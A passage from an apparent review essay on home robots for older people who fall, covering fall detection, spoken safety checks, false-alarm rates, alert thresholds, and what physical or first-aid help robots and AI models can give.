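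*A ROS-Based Multi-Modal Architecture for Fall Detection and Response* (Zoughalian, Tarakli and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to a full test. Eight adults aged 24 to 31 wore a smartwatch in a laboratory laid out like a flat. They fell forwards and backwards on to a mat, knelt to pick something up, and lay down on a couch. When the watch registered a possible fall, a wheeled humanoid robot called ARI visited up to four places in turn until its camera found someone who appeared to have fallen. It then asked questions such as "Are you alright?" and classified the person as responsive or unresponsive. This took 43.5 seconds on average, 27 to find the person and 16.5 to complete the questions. The system worked from start to finish in 90.6 per cent of trials. The search would take longer in a real home, which has more rooms and more clutter, but a radio locator like the one Capra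 and colleagues used could eliminate most of it.

The sequence stopped there because the team had not yet built the alert to a carer. The two categories are also too coarse for deciding whether to send that alert. A woman who replies that she has broken her hip would count as responsive, but she needs an ambulance. This case was not tested, because the volunteers who answered had all been told to say that they were unhurt.

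ARI asks its questions only if both the watch and the camera indicate a fall, and this is a more serious weakness than the speed of its search. The camera check reduces false alarms, but it can also make the robot miss a real fall. If a woman falls in the bathroom with the door shut, the watch registers the fall but the camera never sees her. The robot should therefore treat a failed search like an unanswered question and send the alert. Hobbit did something similar when it could not find its user.

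A robot that cannot move can still check an alarm from a worn sensor if the user also wears a camera. *Robot-assisted homecare for older adults* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes ASCCBot, a tabletop robot that cannot detect a fall in another room by itself. Its user wears a small unit with a motion sensor, camera, microphone and speaker. When the unit senses a possible fall, it sends pictures to the robot, which analyses them and alerts carers if they show a fall. The combined system was right 84 per cent of the time. It can detect falls behind a closed bathroom door, although many people would not want to wear a camera there.

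### Asking the person and letting her choose who comes

In the simplest safety check, the robot either concludes that the person is fine or calls for help. That leaves out people who want help but not the kind the robot would send. The Cambridge woman who did not press her alarm because she was afraid of going to hospital might have accepted a visit from a relative.

*Development of an automated speech recognition interface for personal emergency response systems* (Hamill, Young and colleagues, 2009) describes a prototype that questions the person after an alarm. A recorded voice asks yes-or-no questions through a speaker, and ceiling microphones pick up her answers. She can ask for an ambulance, one of two people she has named in advance, or a live operator, or she can say it was a false alarm. If she doesn't answer, or the system can't work out what she wants, it connects her to the operator.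 The order of the questions can vary, so that a nursing-home resident is asked about the nursing desk first and someone at home is asked about the ambulance first.

Four healthy adults in their twenties each acted out three situations: an injury that needed an ambulance, a fall after which they wanted only their daughter called, and a false alarm. The system misheard or missed 11 of the 52 words they spoke, yet all 12 conversations ended with the right choice because it asked people to confirm each choice before acting on it. People spoke most of the missed words before the recorded question had finished, while the microphone was still off, and somebody in pain is likely to answer early too.

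A confirmation fails if the system makes two mistakes in a row. The system got 21 per cent of words wrong, so the chance of that is about 4 per cent (0.21 × 0.21), which Hamill and colleagues considered far too high for an emergency. They proposed a special phrase that would restart the conversation at any time. Speech recognition has improved since then, and the ARI robot's newer software classified every reply correctly, although the volunteers were following a script. Noise is still a problem. In a harder test with a larger vocabulary, the 2009 system recognised nothing when background noise was as loud as the speech, and a television turned up for someone with poor hearing could easily be that loud.

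Smart Companion deals with mishearing by asking several times. If it gets no answer, or one it cannot interpret, it repeats the question and lists the replies it can recognize. After two failures it asks again in a sterner tone, and after two more it notifies an emergency service. This seems better than the robot dog's single question followed by a minute of silence, because it gives a drowsy or confused person several chances to respond.

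Repeating a question cannot prevent a false alarm when nobody is there to answer. Feilacher and colleagues placed the robot with six people aged 60 to 80 who lived alone, for a month each, and it raised one false alarm. It had mistaken a pile of clothes for a person on the floor while the participant was elsewhere, and it got no answer. Smart Companion sends a picture with its alert, which should let the recipient spot such a mistake quickly.

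### What does a robot gain by moving?

Furniture can block part of a fixed camera's view. The robot dog's software can detect closed eyes only if the person's face is turned towards the webcam, which it may not be after a real fall. A mobile robot can look from another side and ask its question from close by. A single robot can also cover several rooms if the doors are open and no stairs are in the way.

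Sánchez-Girón and colleagues tested whether moving closer helps a robot recognise a fall. A person lay on the floor in various positions, either 2.5 or 4 metres from a wheeled Temi robot. The robot judged whether the person had fallen, drove to about 1.5 metres away and judged again. Its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in ten of the 12 trials, sometimes from about 0.7 to above 0.99. In the other two, it dropped slightly from above 0.99. The team also shows an example in which the robot moved to get a clear view of a person who had been partly hidden behind an object.

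Driving closer changed few of the robot's answers, since it had already recognised the fallen person from a distance in nearly every trial. Somebody was lying on the floor in all 12 trials, so the experiment could not show whether driving closer helps a robot reject a false alarm, which is the main reason for sending one to check. In two trials the robot also mistook a coat for a second person, and after moving it corrected the mistake in one but not the other.

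Smart Companion provides the longest test of a moving robot in people's homes, at 184 days. The robot made 208 cleaning and search runs, slightly more than one a day, so someone who falls just after a run and cannot make herself heard may lie on the floor until the next day. The team acknowledges that the robot is not suited to a rapid response and recommends pairing it with a fast sensor that would send it to look. The people the robot found on the floor were participants who had lain down to try it out. None of these studies compared a moving robot with fixed sensors in the same home, so it is unknown whether the robot would bring help sooner.

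### Making sure that somebody has received the alert

Engineers have thoroughly tested the links between machines. Capra and colleagues sent about 400,000 simulated alarms from the worn tag to the robot's tag. All arrived within 106 milliseconds, although about one in ten needed a second attempt. In Smart Companion, each component must acknowledge the signals it receives, and the system retries failed actions.

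Making sure an alert reaches a person is harder. The robot dog's laptop can show a warning on its own screen and other devices in the home, and send emails and text messages. Each channel works independently, so a failed email does not delay the others, and the software records any failure. But Meng and colleagues did not measure whether messages reached anyone outside the home. Even a text message that arrives may go unread until morning if the daughter is asleep with her phone on silent.

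A telephone call is better for confirming that an alert has arrived, because the two sides can talk to each other. Hobbit and MobiNa both start such a conversation. A robot that rings a private number still has to tell whether a person or voicemail has answered. It could ask whoever answers to press a key or say that they are on their way, and ring the next person on the list if nobody does so within a minute or two.

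The prototype by Hamill and colleagues has a suitable call list, with two named contacts and an operator, although it only played recordings and placed no real calls. Any such list should end with a staffed service, since relatives and neighbours are sometimes all unavailable. Once somebody has agreed to come, the robot can tell the person on the floor who is coming and how long they expect to take.

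## How sure must a robot be before it alerts or acts?

Falls are rare compared with a person's other activities over a year, so even a detector that seldom makes a mistake can produce far more false alarms than real ones. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. Asking someone if she is hurt does little harm if she is fine, but trying to lift her can injure her.

### Why most alarms are false

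*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a fall detector on people going about their ordinary days. The researchers trained its software on falls that ten young adults had staged in a laboratory, then ran it on recordings from motion sensors worn by nine residents of a Canadian nursing home, aged 76 to 94. One resident fell during the 214 hours of recording, and the detector detected it. It also gave ten false alarms, or about 0.05 an hour.

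At 0.05 false alarms an hour, a woman who wears the sensor for 16 waking hours a day gets about 290 false alarms a year. If she falls twice a year and the detector catches both falls, under 1 per cent of the alarms are real.

A safety check greatly raises the proportion of alerts that are real. Suppose that after every alarm the robot asks whether she is all right, and her answers cancel 95 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones. About 15 false alarms a year still get through, along with the two real falls, so only about 12 per cent of the alerts are real.

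The assumption that the check never dismisses a real emergency is generous. If it wrongly cleared one real fall in ten, perhaps because she said she was fine and then couldn't get up, the share of alerts that were real would drop only to 11 per cent. The responder would hardly notice, but about once every five years she would fall and the robot would call nobody.

The proportion of alarms that are real also depends on how often the wearer falls. Aziz and colleagues ran the same software on ten patients at a Stuttgart hospital who had progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that impairs balance. It detected seven of their nine falls and gave 26 false alarms in 172 hours, three times the nursing-home rate. Yet 21 per cent of the alarms were real, against 9 per cent in the nursing home, because these patients fell so often. The recordings came from a larger study of falls, so they may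 contain more falls than an ordinary week. A robot should therefore treat an alarm as more likely to be real if the person has fallen several times this month than if she has not fallen for years.

Five adults aged 26 to 35 also wore the sensors, for about 29 hours in total, and had no false alarms. This is little reassurance, because at the nursing-home rate a test that long would produce no false alarms about a quarter of the time.

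### False-alarm rates in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have changed since 2017, but few researchers have measured how often the newer ones go wrong in ordinary life. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, recorded a lived-in bedroom with a microphone and a thermal camera, which shows a warm body but not a face. When sound and movement suggested that something had happened, the system cut a short clip and sent it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model from Google. If the model classified the clip as a fall, the device would ask whether the person was okay.

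In 76 hours of ordinary life, the model reviewed 395 clips and classified none of them as a fall. But it recognised only four of the nine falls that the researchers staged in view of the camera. Two conventional detectors, which had caught 94 and 100 per cent of falls in a laboratory test, caught seven and six of the nine, respectively. In the bedroom they also raised 23.9 and 14.2 false alarms a day. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) also reports a notable drop in performance when fall detectors trained on recorded data run live.

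Most of the AI model's misses came from one instruction not to count a person going out of view as a fall. When the researchers removed it, the model detected all nine visible falls and 13 of 15 whose landing was hidden from the camera, with no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips. It also classified two deliberate lie-downs as falls.

These results are promising but limited. There were no false alarms in 76 hours, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 a day, or about 440 a year. Junca and Junca left out an afternoon when they were testing the device and the model reported one more fall. They work for Senecta, the company developing the device, and staged the falls themselves. The model also recognised none of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor after a fall, so if it missed a fall, it would probably not detect the person later.

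A 2025 review, *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, describes a system of wearable sensors and radio beacons that detected 92 per cent of falls and gave 0.65 false alarms a day. Its recordings contained 270 seconds of falling in more than two million seconds of data.

The table converts these rates to yearly figures, assuming the 2017 sensor is used 16 hours a day and the thermal camera 24.

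| Detector | Falls caught | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues, nursing home | 1 of 1 | About 290 |
| Aziz and colleagues, hospital patients | 7 of 9 | About 880 |
| Multiple sclerosis system | 92% | About 240 |
| Junca and Junca, AI model | 4 of 9 (staged) | None seen; up to about 440 |
| Junca and Junca, trained classifier | 6 of 9 (staged) | About 5,200 |
| Junca and Junca, simple rule for rapid descents | 7 of 9 (staged) | About 8,700 |

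Developers often report a percentage instead, which can mislead. *TaFall* (2026) gives a false-alarm rate of 0.00126 per cent for a thermal sensor in a long test in homes, and warns that a rate of even 2 per cent could mean dozens of needless alerts a day. The number of false alarms a household gets at a given rate depends on how often the system makes a judgement. At one judgement a second, 0.00126 per cent comes to about one false alarm a day. The 2017 detector made roughly one judgement a second, and its ten false alarms in the nursing home were about 0.0013 per cent of its judgements.

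Scripted trials have a similar problem. In *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection*, a system that combines a camera with floor sensors gave two false alarms in 80 trials, both when volunteers deliberately lay down fast. To convert that into a daily rate, we would need to know how often people lie down that way at home. In *costream* (2025), tests on pre-cut clips and tests on continuous recordings favoured different methods in 6 of 20 comparisons, so a developer who relies on clips could choose the wrong detector.

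A robot can avoid many errors by waiting a little longer before it decides. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture* describes an infrared sensor that flagged every time someone lay down for 20 seconds or more, but also gave about 100 false alerts for each hour that people were not lying down. Its software confirmed a posture after a fifth of a second, and waiting ten seconds instead would make almost no difference to someone who cannot get up.

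### Large alert programmes

The Hefei programme has a much lower rate, with a dozen or so alerts a day from over 600 homes, or about seven per home per year. Xinhua does not report what share were real emergencies. The rate is low partly because some of the rules wait a long time before sending an alert. A door that has not moved for 24 hours is a better sign of trouble than a sudden jolt, but waiting that long could leave the woman in the kitchen on the floor until the next evening.

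South Korea runs a similar service on a national scale. According to Segye Ilbo's *노인 4명 중 1명꼴 혼자 거주…‘응급안전 장비’ 신청할 수 있다* ("One in four older people lives alone and can apply for emergency safety equipment"), about 280,000 households used it in 2025 and staff responded to 385,066 alerts, or about 1.4 per household. In 91 per cent of cases, a worker checked on the person because the sensors had detected no activity. Only 25,083 alerts came from people calling for help. The article does not give the share of real emergencies either.

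JoongAng Ilbo's *‘고독사’ 막는 응급안전알림서비스, 노후 기기 오작동으로 오히려 ‘깜짝’* ("Ageing devices in a service against lonely deaths startle their users") reports that equipment in an older version of the Korean service sent 597,875 emergency reports to the fire services from 2015 to 2018. Faulty or oversensitive devices caused 38 per cent of them. Cigarette smoke, steam and insect spray could set off a sensor. The fire service rang the home first and sent a crew if nobody answered. Crews set out about 1,800 times a year.

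### What do errors cost?

Watches and phones that call the emergency services directly have produced many false alarms. A watch calls 911, the American emergency number, if its wearer does not respond within 20 seconds of a suspected fall or crash (Elkhorn Media Group, *Walla Walla smartwatch users*, 2025). Dispatchers ring back silent calls. In one weekend in 2022, the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, handled 71 automatic crash alerts from skiers' phones and watches, none of them an emergency (MacRumors, 2022). Dispatchers take calls in order, so each alert could delay someone who needed help. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) reports more than 300 accidental alerts in one Wisconsin county in a single weekend in 2023. *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) links the latest part of the state's increase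 to emergency shortcuts on Android phones.

The volume may still be growing. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, cites an expert forecast that smart devices would trigger a third of all emergency calls in 2026.

Frequent false alarms can also weaken the response to a real emergency. A rural fire department in Manitoba received 12 iPhone crash alerts in 2026, four of them real. HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge* reports that the department no longer sends a full team to each alert, because the chief does not want 45 people looking for a phone in a ditch. He still advises people to keep the feature on, since one alert got his crew on the way to a burning lorry crash before anybody rang 911. Salaz's *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* reports about five false alarms for every real emergency in the Colorado mountains.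 Volunteers there once searched for a crash at night while the vehicle's owner was safe at home.

Most of these alerts concern crashes and sport, so the ratios do not apply to older people at home. Needless alarms probably affect the people who answer them in the same way, though. Nurses and carers who hear too many respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Relatives could do the same after repeated needless trips.

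False alarms also burden the older person, who has to answer the robot or explain herself to a call centre. Capra and colleagues warn that people who have to do this often are less likely to keep wearing the sensor. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* also names false alarms as a source of distrust among users and carers. A robot can't detect falls once it is switched off, and Junca and Junca say that a household will switch off a device that interrupts it twice a day, though they give no evidence for that number.

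Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter, but it will then miss more emergencies. Some devices miss many emergencies and still raise many false alarms. Aziz and colleagues cite a six-month trial in nursing homes in which a pendant detected 17 of 89 falls, and 111 of its 128 alerts were false.

### When is an alert worth sending?

The robot can weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Let p be the probability that there is an emergency, B the benefit of acting if it is real, and H the harm of acting if it is not. Acting has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H, so the robot should act if

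pB > (1 − p)H

Rearranging this gives the threshold, p*, above which acting is worthwhile:

p* = H / (H + B)

Suppose a needless alert does 1 unit of harm and a timely alert in a real emergency does 50 units of good. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The numbers of units here and below are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

With these values, the robot should not send an alert every time the 2017 detector goes off, because under 1 per cent of those alarms are real. It should send one if the safety check fails to clear the alarm, because the probability that the alarm is real has then risen to about 12 per cent, which justifies an alert even though most alerts will be false.

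The threshold depends on who receives the alert. If sending an ambulance unnecessarily does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10/60, or 17 per cent. A robot that is 12 per cent sure of an emergency should therefore ring the daughter or a call centre rather than send for a crew directly. Whoever answers can look through the camera and call an ambulance if the woman is on the floor. If nobody answers, the case for sending a crew becomes stronger.

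The Manitoba chief's advice fits the same rule. When one alert in three is real, keeping the feature on makes sense as long as a wasted trip does less than half as much harm as a useful trip does good.

In practice, p is hard to obtain. The score that Meng and colleagues calculate for their robot dog is not a probability. A detected fall scores 0.55, but this does not mean that 55 per cent of such detections are emergencies. To find the real figure, engineers would have to run the system in many homes and record how often detections with each score were real emergencies. That could take a long time, since no real emergency occurred in 18 homes during the Hobbit trials.

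### Doing nothing, asking or alerting

The same reasoning appears in work on office software. Meng and colleagues took their rule about resolving uncertainty by dialogue from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar without asking.

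Horvitz assigns a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants the service. B is the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user wants the service, and H is the difference when she does not. The expected values of acting and of not acting are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and they cross at p*.

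Asking the user first is a third option. A question annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted calendar does, but it helps an interested user slightly less than opening the calendar at once. The best choice therefore depends on how likely the user is to want the calendar, with two thresholds: do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one.

A robot's safety check has the same structure. Suppose an alert still brings 50 units of benefit in an emergency and does 1 unit of harm otherwise. If there is no emergency, suppose that asking first does 0.1 units of harm, half from bothering the person and half from the 5 per cent of false alarms that still get through. If there is an emergency, asking delays help, and for a woman with a broken hip, a minute's delay might do 0.1 units of harm. The robot should then ask if the probability of an emergency is between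 about 0.2 and 90 per cent, and alert without asking only if it is higher.

In a cardiac arrest, going by the Dutch figure of 6 per cent a minute, the same delay reduces the 50 units by about 3. The upper threshold falls to 23 per cent. A robot with good reason to suspect a cardiac arrest should therefore alert first and talk to the person afterwards.

A check that misses real emergencies does even more harm than a slow one. If it misses one in ten, it adds an average of 5 units of harm per real emergency, and the upper threshold for the woman with the broken hip falls from 90 to about 15 per cent.

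LookOut and the robot dog treat silence in opposite ways. When a user did not answer LookOut's question, the program waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want the service. It then treated her silence as a sign that she was busy, apologised and disappeared. The robot dog treats silence as a reason to raise the alarm, so it shortens the wait as the signs get worse.

Horvitz also recommends that a program do less when it is uncertain, as long as it does the smaller task correctly. If LookOut could not tell which day an email meant, it showed the whole week. Similarly, a robot could send a picture and report "she is on the floor and not answering" instead of guessing that she has had a stroke.

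The thresholds can change with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so a program should then be surer before it acts. LookOut also let users set the values themselves. A household could do the same, for instance by accepting more questions from the robot during the week after a hospital stay. Designers who choose a threshold directly, as Meng and colleagues did, still assume some ratio of benefit to harm, and with Horvitz's method they would have to state it.

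### Intervening after the alert

Once the robot has sent an alert, help is on its way, so the benefit of an intervention should include only what it adds before help arrives. Intervening can also go wrong in more ways than alerting. The robot may be mistaken about whether there is an emergency, or it may be right and still choose the wrong act, such as pulling a woman with a broken hip to her feet.

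Suppose the right act gains 30 units and the wrong one loses 40, and that any physical intervention does 20 units of harm if there is no emergency. If the robot chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time, the average gain in a real emergency is

0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 9

This replaces B in the formula, so the threshold is 20/(20 + 9), or 69 per cent. If the robot is right only half the time, the average gain is 15 − 20 = −5. Acting then does harm on average even when the emergency is certain, so the robot should never act.

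| How often the robot chooses the right act | Average gain in a real emergency | Probability of an emergency needed before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 40% |
| 90% | 23 | 47% |
| 80% | 16 | 56% |
| 70% | 9 | 69% |
| 60% | 2 | 91% |
| 50% | −5 | Never |

When a safety check goes unanswered, the probability of an emergency is 12 per cent, which is too low to justify the robot acting even if it always chooses the right act. If a call-centre operator looks through the camera and confirms that the woman has collapsed, the probability is close to 100 per cent, but the robot must still choose the right act more than 57 per cent of the time to do more good than harm. Better fall detection therefore cannot make up for a robot's poor medical judgement.

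The answer also depends on how far away the responder is. If a neighbour is two minutes from the door, the right action may gain only 10 units. If the ambulance is an hour away, the same action may gain 90. A wrong action may also do more damage when nobody is coming to correct it. The last row of the table accounts for this.

| Responder | Right act gains | Wrong act loses | Threshold if right 70% of the time | Threshold if right 50% of the time |
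|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes away | 10 | 40 | Never | Never |
| The case above | 30 | 40 | 69% | Never |
| An hour away | 90 | 40 | 28% | 44% |
| An hour away, with nobody to correct a mistake | 90 | 80 | 34% | 80% |

A robot that should never touch a person when help is close can sometimes be right to do so when the wait is long. But a longer wait strengthens the case for acting only if the robot can do something useful in the meantime. In a cardiac arrest, chest compressions do far more good when the ambulance crew is 15 minutes away than when it is at the door. Pulling up someone with a broken hip does her no good however long the ambulance takes, so it would be better to find a responder who lives closer.

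## What physical help could a robot give?

After a robot sends an alert, it may be alone with the person for ten minutes or several hours. The help it might give in that time ranges from unlocking the front door, which doesn't require a body, to performing chest compressions, which many humanoid robots aren't strong enough to do.

### Doors, stoves and errands

To let an ambulance crew in without breaking the door down, a robot only has to send a command to a motorised lock. But if it unlocked the door with every alert and sent 15 false alerts a year, as in the example above, it would leave a woman's home open 15 times a year, sometimes at night, with nobody on the way. Nobody needs the door unlocked until a responder is outside, so the robot could wait until the call-centre operator confirms that the crew has arrived, or send the daughter a code that works once. If the lock's battery is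 flat, a neighbour with an ordinary key can open the door.

Switching off the stove is safer still if the robot works through a cut-off device that can turn the stove off but never on. Turning the knob by hand takes much more skill, because the robot has to find the right knob, turn it the right way and check the result. On a gas hob, a half-turned knob can let unburnt gas into the room. TechNode reports that a robot from Galaxea AI made toast and poured drinks in a mock home at a trade show. When somebody moved the cup, the robot tipped the jug upright before anything spilled and resumed pouring once it had the cup in place. This is impressive, but a maker's demonstration in a mock home is weak evidence that a robot could deal with a pan on fire in a real kitchen.

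Some older people seem to want this sort of help. In a survey of 104 people aged 65 or over, described in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 30.8 per cent wanted robots to deal with gas, door locks and wandering.

A robot that can fetch a phone can usually place the call itself, so fetching one is rarely worthwhile. A defibrillator would be more useful, but few homes have one. The nearest may be in a cabinet down the street, so the robot would have to get through the front door and perhaps use stairs, and someone would still have to stick the pads on the patient. Fetching a defibrillator makes most sense when it is close by, such as in a hall cupboard, and someone is already doing compressions, because that person can continue while the robot brings it. If the robot drops it or picks up the wrong bag, little is lost as long as the robot stays out of the way. But Hobbit's poor record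 at picking things up in people's homes suggests that nobody should rely on a robot to do this.

### Can AI give safe first-aid advice?

A robot doesn't need arms to coach someone through an emergency, and coaching helps most when somebody else is in the house. A man who finds his wife collapsed can do chest compressions if a voice tells him where to press and how fast. Ambulance dispatchers already give these instructions by phone, and a robot could start before the call connects.

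The most encouraging results come from ChatCPR, an AI CPR coach. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, researchers first gave general-purpose AI models simulated emergencies and scored their instructions against a checklist. The models averaged 90 per cent on basic steps, such as where to press, and 70 per cent on advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The team then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials and compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real emergency calls. ChatCPR covered 100 per cent of the basic steps and 99 per cent of the advanced ones, while the dispatchers covered 85 and 63 per cent.

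The checklist measures whether the instructions were complete, not whether a frightened bystander would have followed them. A dispatcher who leaves out a step may be busy calming the caller. Complete instructions can also be too long. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* found in a simulation that short prompts, each naming one action, were linked to faster and more accurate recognition of cardiac arrest and a quicker start to compressions. ChatCPR's developers present it as support for dispatchers and want trials in real emergencies.

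General first aid is harder because the software must first work out what is wrong. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) tested a small AI model that runs on a phone, which a robot might need when the internet is down. They put 41 questions to seven versions, and four much larger models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The best version averaged 2.51. At least one of the four scoring models found a dangerous instruction in eight of that version's 41 answers, but all four agreed on only four of these. The list of dangerous instructions included pulling an object out of a wound, giving water to an unconscious person and moving someone with a suspected spinal injury without keeping the spine in line. A medical professional who scored a sample of the answers gave similar scores.

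Salvi and colleagues also had the model check its own answers and replace any it rated unsafe. This barely changed the average score, so a robot maker could not fix a model that gives poor advice simply by having it review its answers.

The test assumed that no ambulance was near, so an answer that only told the user to call the emergency services could not score above 2. That is too harsh for a robot that has already sent its alert, because "lie still, somebody is coming" is often the best advice it can give. The test also followed guidelines from Australia and New Zealand, under which abdominal thrusts for choking count as a dangerous error, although first-aid courses in Britain and the United States teach them. A robot's advice therefore has to follow the guidelines of the country it is in.

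Larger models make a different kind of mistake. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* tested three of them on questions about heart attacks, and all three mixed in first aid for other emergencies, such as severe bleeding, spinal injuries and choking. Someone with chest pain has to pick out the one instruction that matters, to rest and get an ambulance.

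### How well does AI judge urgency?

Before giving advice, the software may have to do triage, which means deciding how urgently a problem needs care, such as an ambulance tonight or a doctor next week. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 variations, producing 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

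In clear emergencies, the software chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within one or two days. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, the software never chose too low a level.

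In borderline cases, the software changed its recommendation in 13 per cent of responses when the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, compared with 3 per cent when it did not. Slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and the rest were towards more urgent care. This matters particularly for a robot in a shared home, where a husband who says that his wife is only tired might have the same effect.

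In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) blame much of the failure on the multiple-choice format. They gave an asthma case to five other AI models, 25 times with lettered options and 25 times without. Three of the models chose the emergency option in 0 to 24 per cent of trials when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. The other two were right every time in both formats.

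The objection is fair, but the models still made mistakes when they could answer freely. On 17 cases written the way a patient might type them, their recommendations matched the correct level only 70 per cent of the time. The researchers used AI to write the cases and classify the answers, and they could not test ChatGPT Health itself. The multiple-choice format is also fairly realistic for a robot, which must ring an ambulance, ring the daughter or ring nobody. The robot can avoid much of the problem by sending its full description to a responder who makes the choice.

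Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases too low, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 8 and Grok 4.1 for 11. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with an existing alternative, the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice line. Both AI models recognised all five emergencies, but the symptom checker missed one, an eye condition that can cause blindness. Five cases are too few to rank the three tools.

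All these tests gave the model a written account of the symptoms. A robot would have to produce that account itself from a camera picture and whatever the woman on the floor manages to say, and any errors in it would add to the model's own. AI triage therefore seems good enough to raise the urgency of an alert, but not to cancel one.

### Why can lifting make an injury worse?

Many people who fall only need help getting up. A robot with arms might be able to give that help, but it can't easily tell these people from those with a fracture.

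A broken hip is usually a break near the top of the thigh bone. Sometimes the broken ends are still in line, and a surgeon can fix them with screws. If somebody pulls the woman to her feet, the ends can slide apart, tear the blood vessels that feed the bone and cause more bleeding and pain. She may then need part of the joint replaced. A broken neck is rarer but worse, because a loose piece of bone can press on the spinal cord and paralyse her. In old age a fall from standing height can break either, and a confused person may not report the pain.

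First-aiders who suspect a spinal injury leave the person where she is unless she is in danger. If they have to turn her, several people roll her together, with one holding her head in line with her body. A robot with two arms can't do this alone.

A robot needs an exception to any rule against moving people, because an unconscious person who is breathing can choke on their tongue or vomit if left on their back. First-aiders turn such a person onto their side even when they are unsure whether the neck is injured. The decision depends on the person's breathing, which a camera across the room may not show.

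Strength is another obstacle. 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) ("Care robot lifts an 'old person' into a wheelchair by itself for the first time") reports on AIREC, a wheeled humanoid from Waseda University in Japan and its partners. In a laboratory, it lifted a manikin from a bed into a wheelchair without human help. The manikin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, and the team had loosely tied its wrists and knees to make it easier to handle. AIREC's shoulders are too weak to lift a person weighing more than about 50 kilograms. It also replayed movements it had learned in simulation without correcting them while moving, so it could not have responded if a person had grabbed its arm or started to slip.

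Robots have lifted people in demonstrations since at least 2011, when, according to the same article, the Japanese robot RIBA-II lifted a patient. Picking someone up from a kitchen floor is harder than transferring them from a bed, because the robot has to reach down to the floor and lift their whole weight from there, perhaps with a table leg in the way.

Simpler machines are closer to everyday use. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes a sliding transfer system for cramped homes and a bed that shifts a patient's position to help prevent pressure sores. Each machine makes one planned movement, for someone whose condition the carer already knows. Something similar could work after a fall. If a responder has spoken to the woman, looked at her through the camera and decided she is unhurt, the robot could bring a sturdy chair so that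 she can push herself up.

### Bleeding and chest compressions

To stop heavy bleeding, a first-aider finds the wound under the clothes and presses hard on it for several minutes. If a forearm wound is still bleeding after ten minutes, the reference answer used by Salvi and colleagues is to put a tourniquet 5 to 7 centimetres above the wound, not over a joint, and write the time on the skin. A robot would need good touch as well as good vision, because it has to feel whether the pad on the wound has slipped. Pressing on a piece of glass drives it deeper, and a tourniquet left on too long can cause the loss of the limb. None of the care robots in this section has been shown to stop bleeding. When the person is awake, the robot can do more good by bringing a clean towel and telling her to press on the wound herself.

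Chest compressions require both speed and force. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation quality parameters from motion capture data* (2018) gives the recommended rate as 100 to 120 a minute. An adult's chest should go down at least five centimetres, which takes several hundred newtons of force, and come all the way back up each time. In *Humanoids in Hospitals*, Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, could not produce the 44 newtons needed to hold a patient's jaw open for a breathing tube. That is about the weight of 4.5 kilograms, and compressions need roughly ten times as much force.

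*Automatic emergency rescue robot*, an entry in the Inventions Geneva catalogue, describes a portable machine that uses AI to align chest compressions and includes a defibrillator and ventilation. The inventors supplied the description, which contains no trial data.

### Machines that already treat people

Medicine has allowed machines to make some life-and-death decisions for years. The best-known example is the automated external defibrillator. A bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the machine reads the heart's electrical activity through them. It advises a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct. On most models, the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock.

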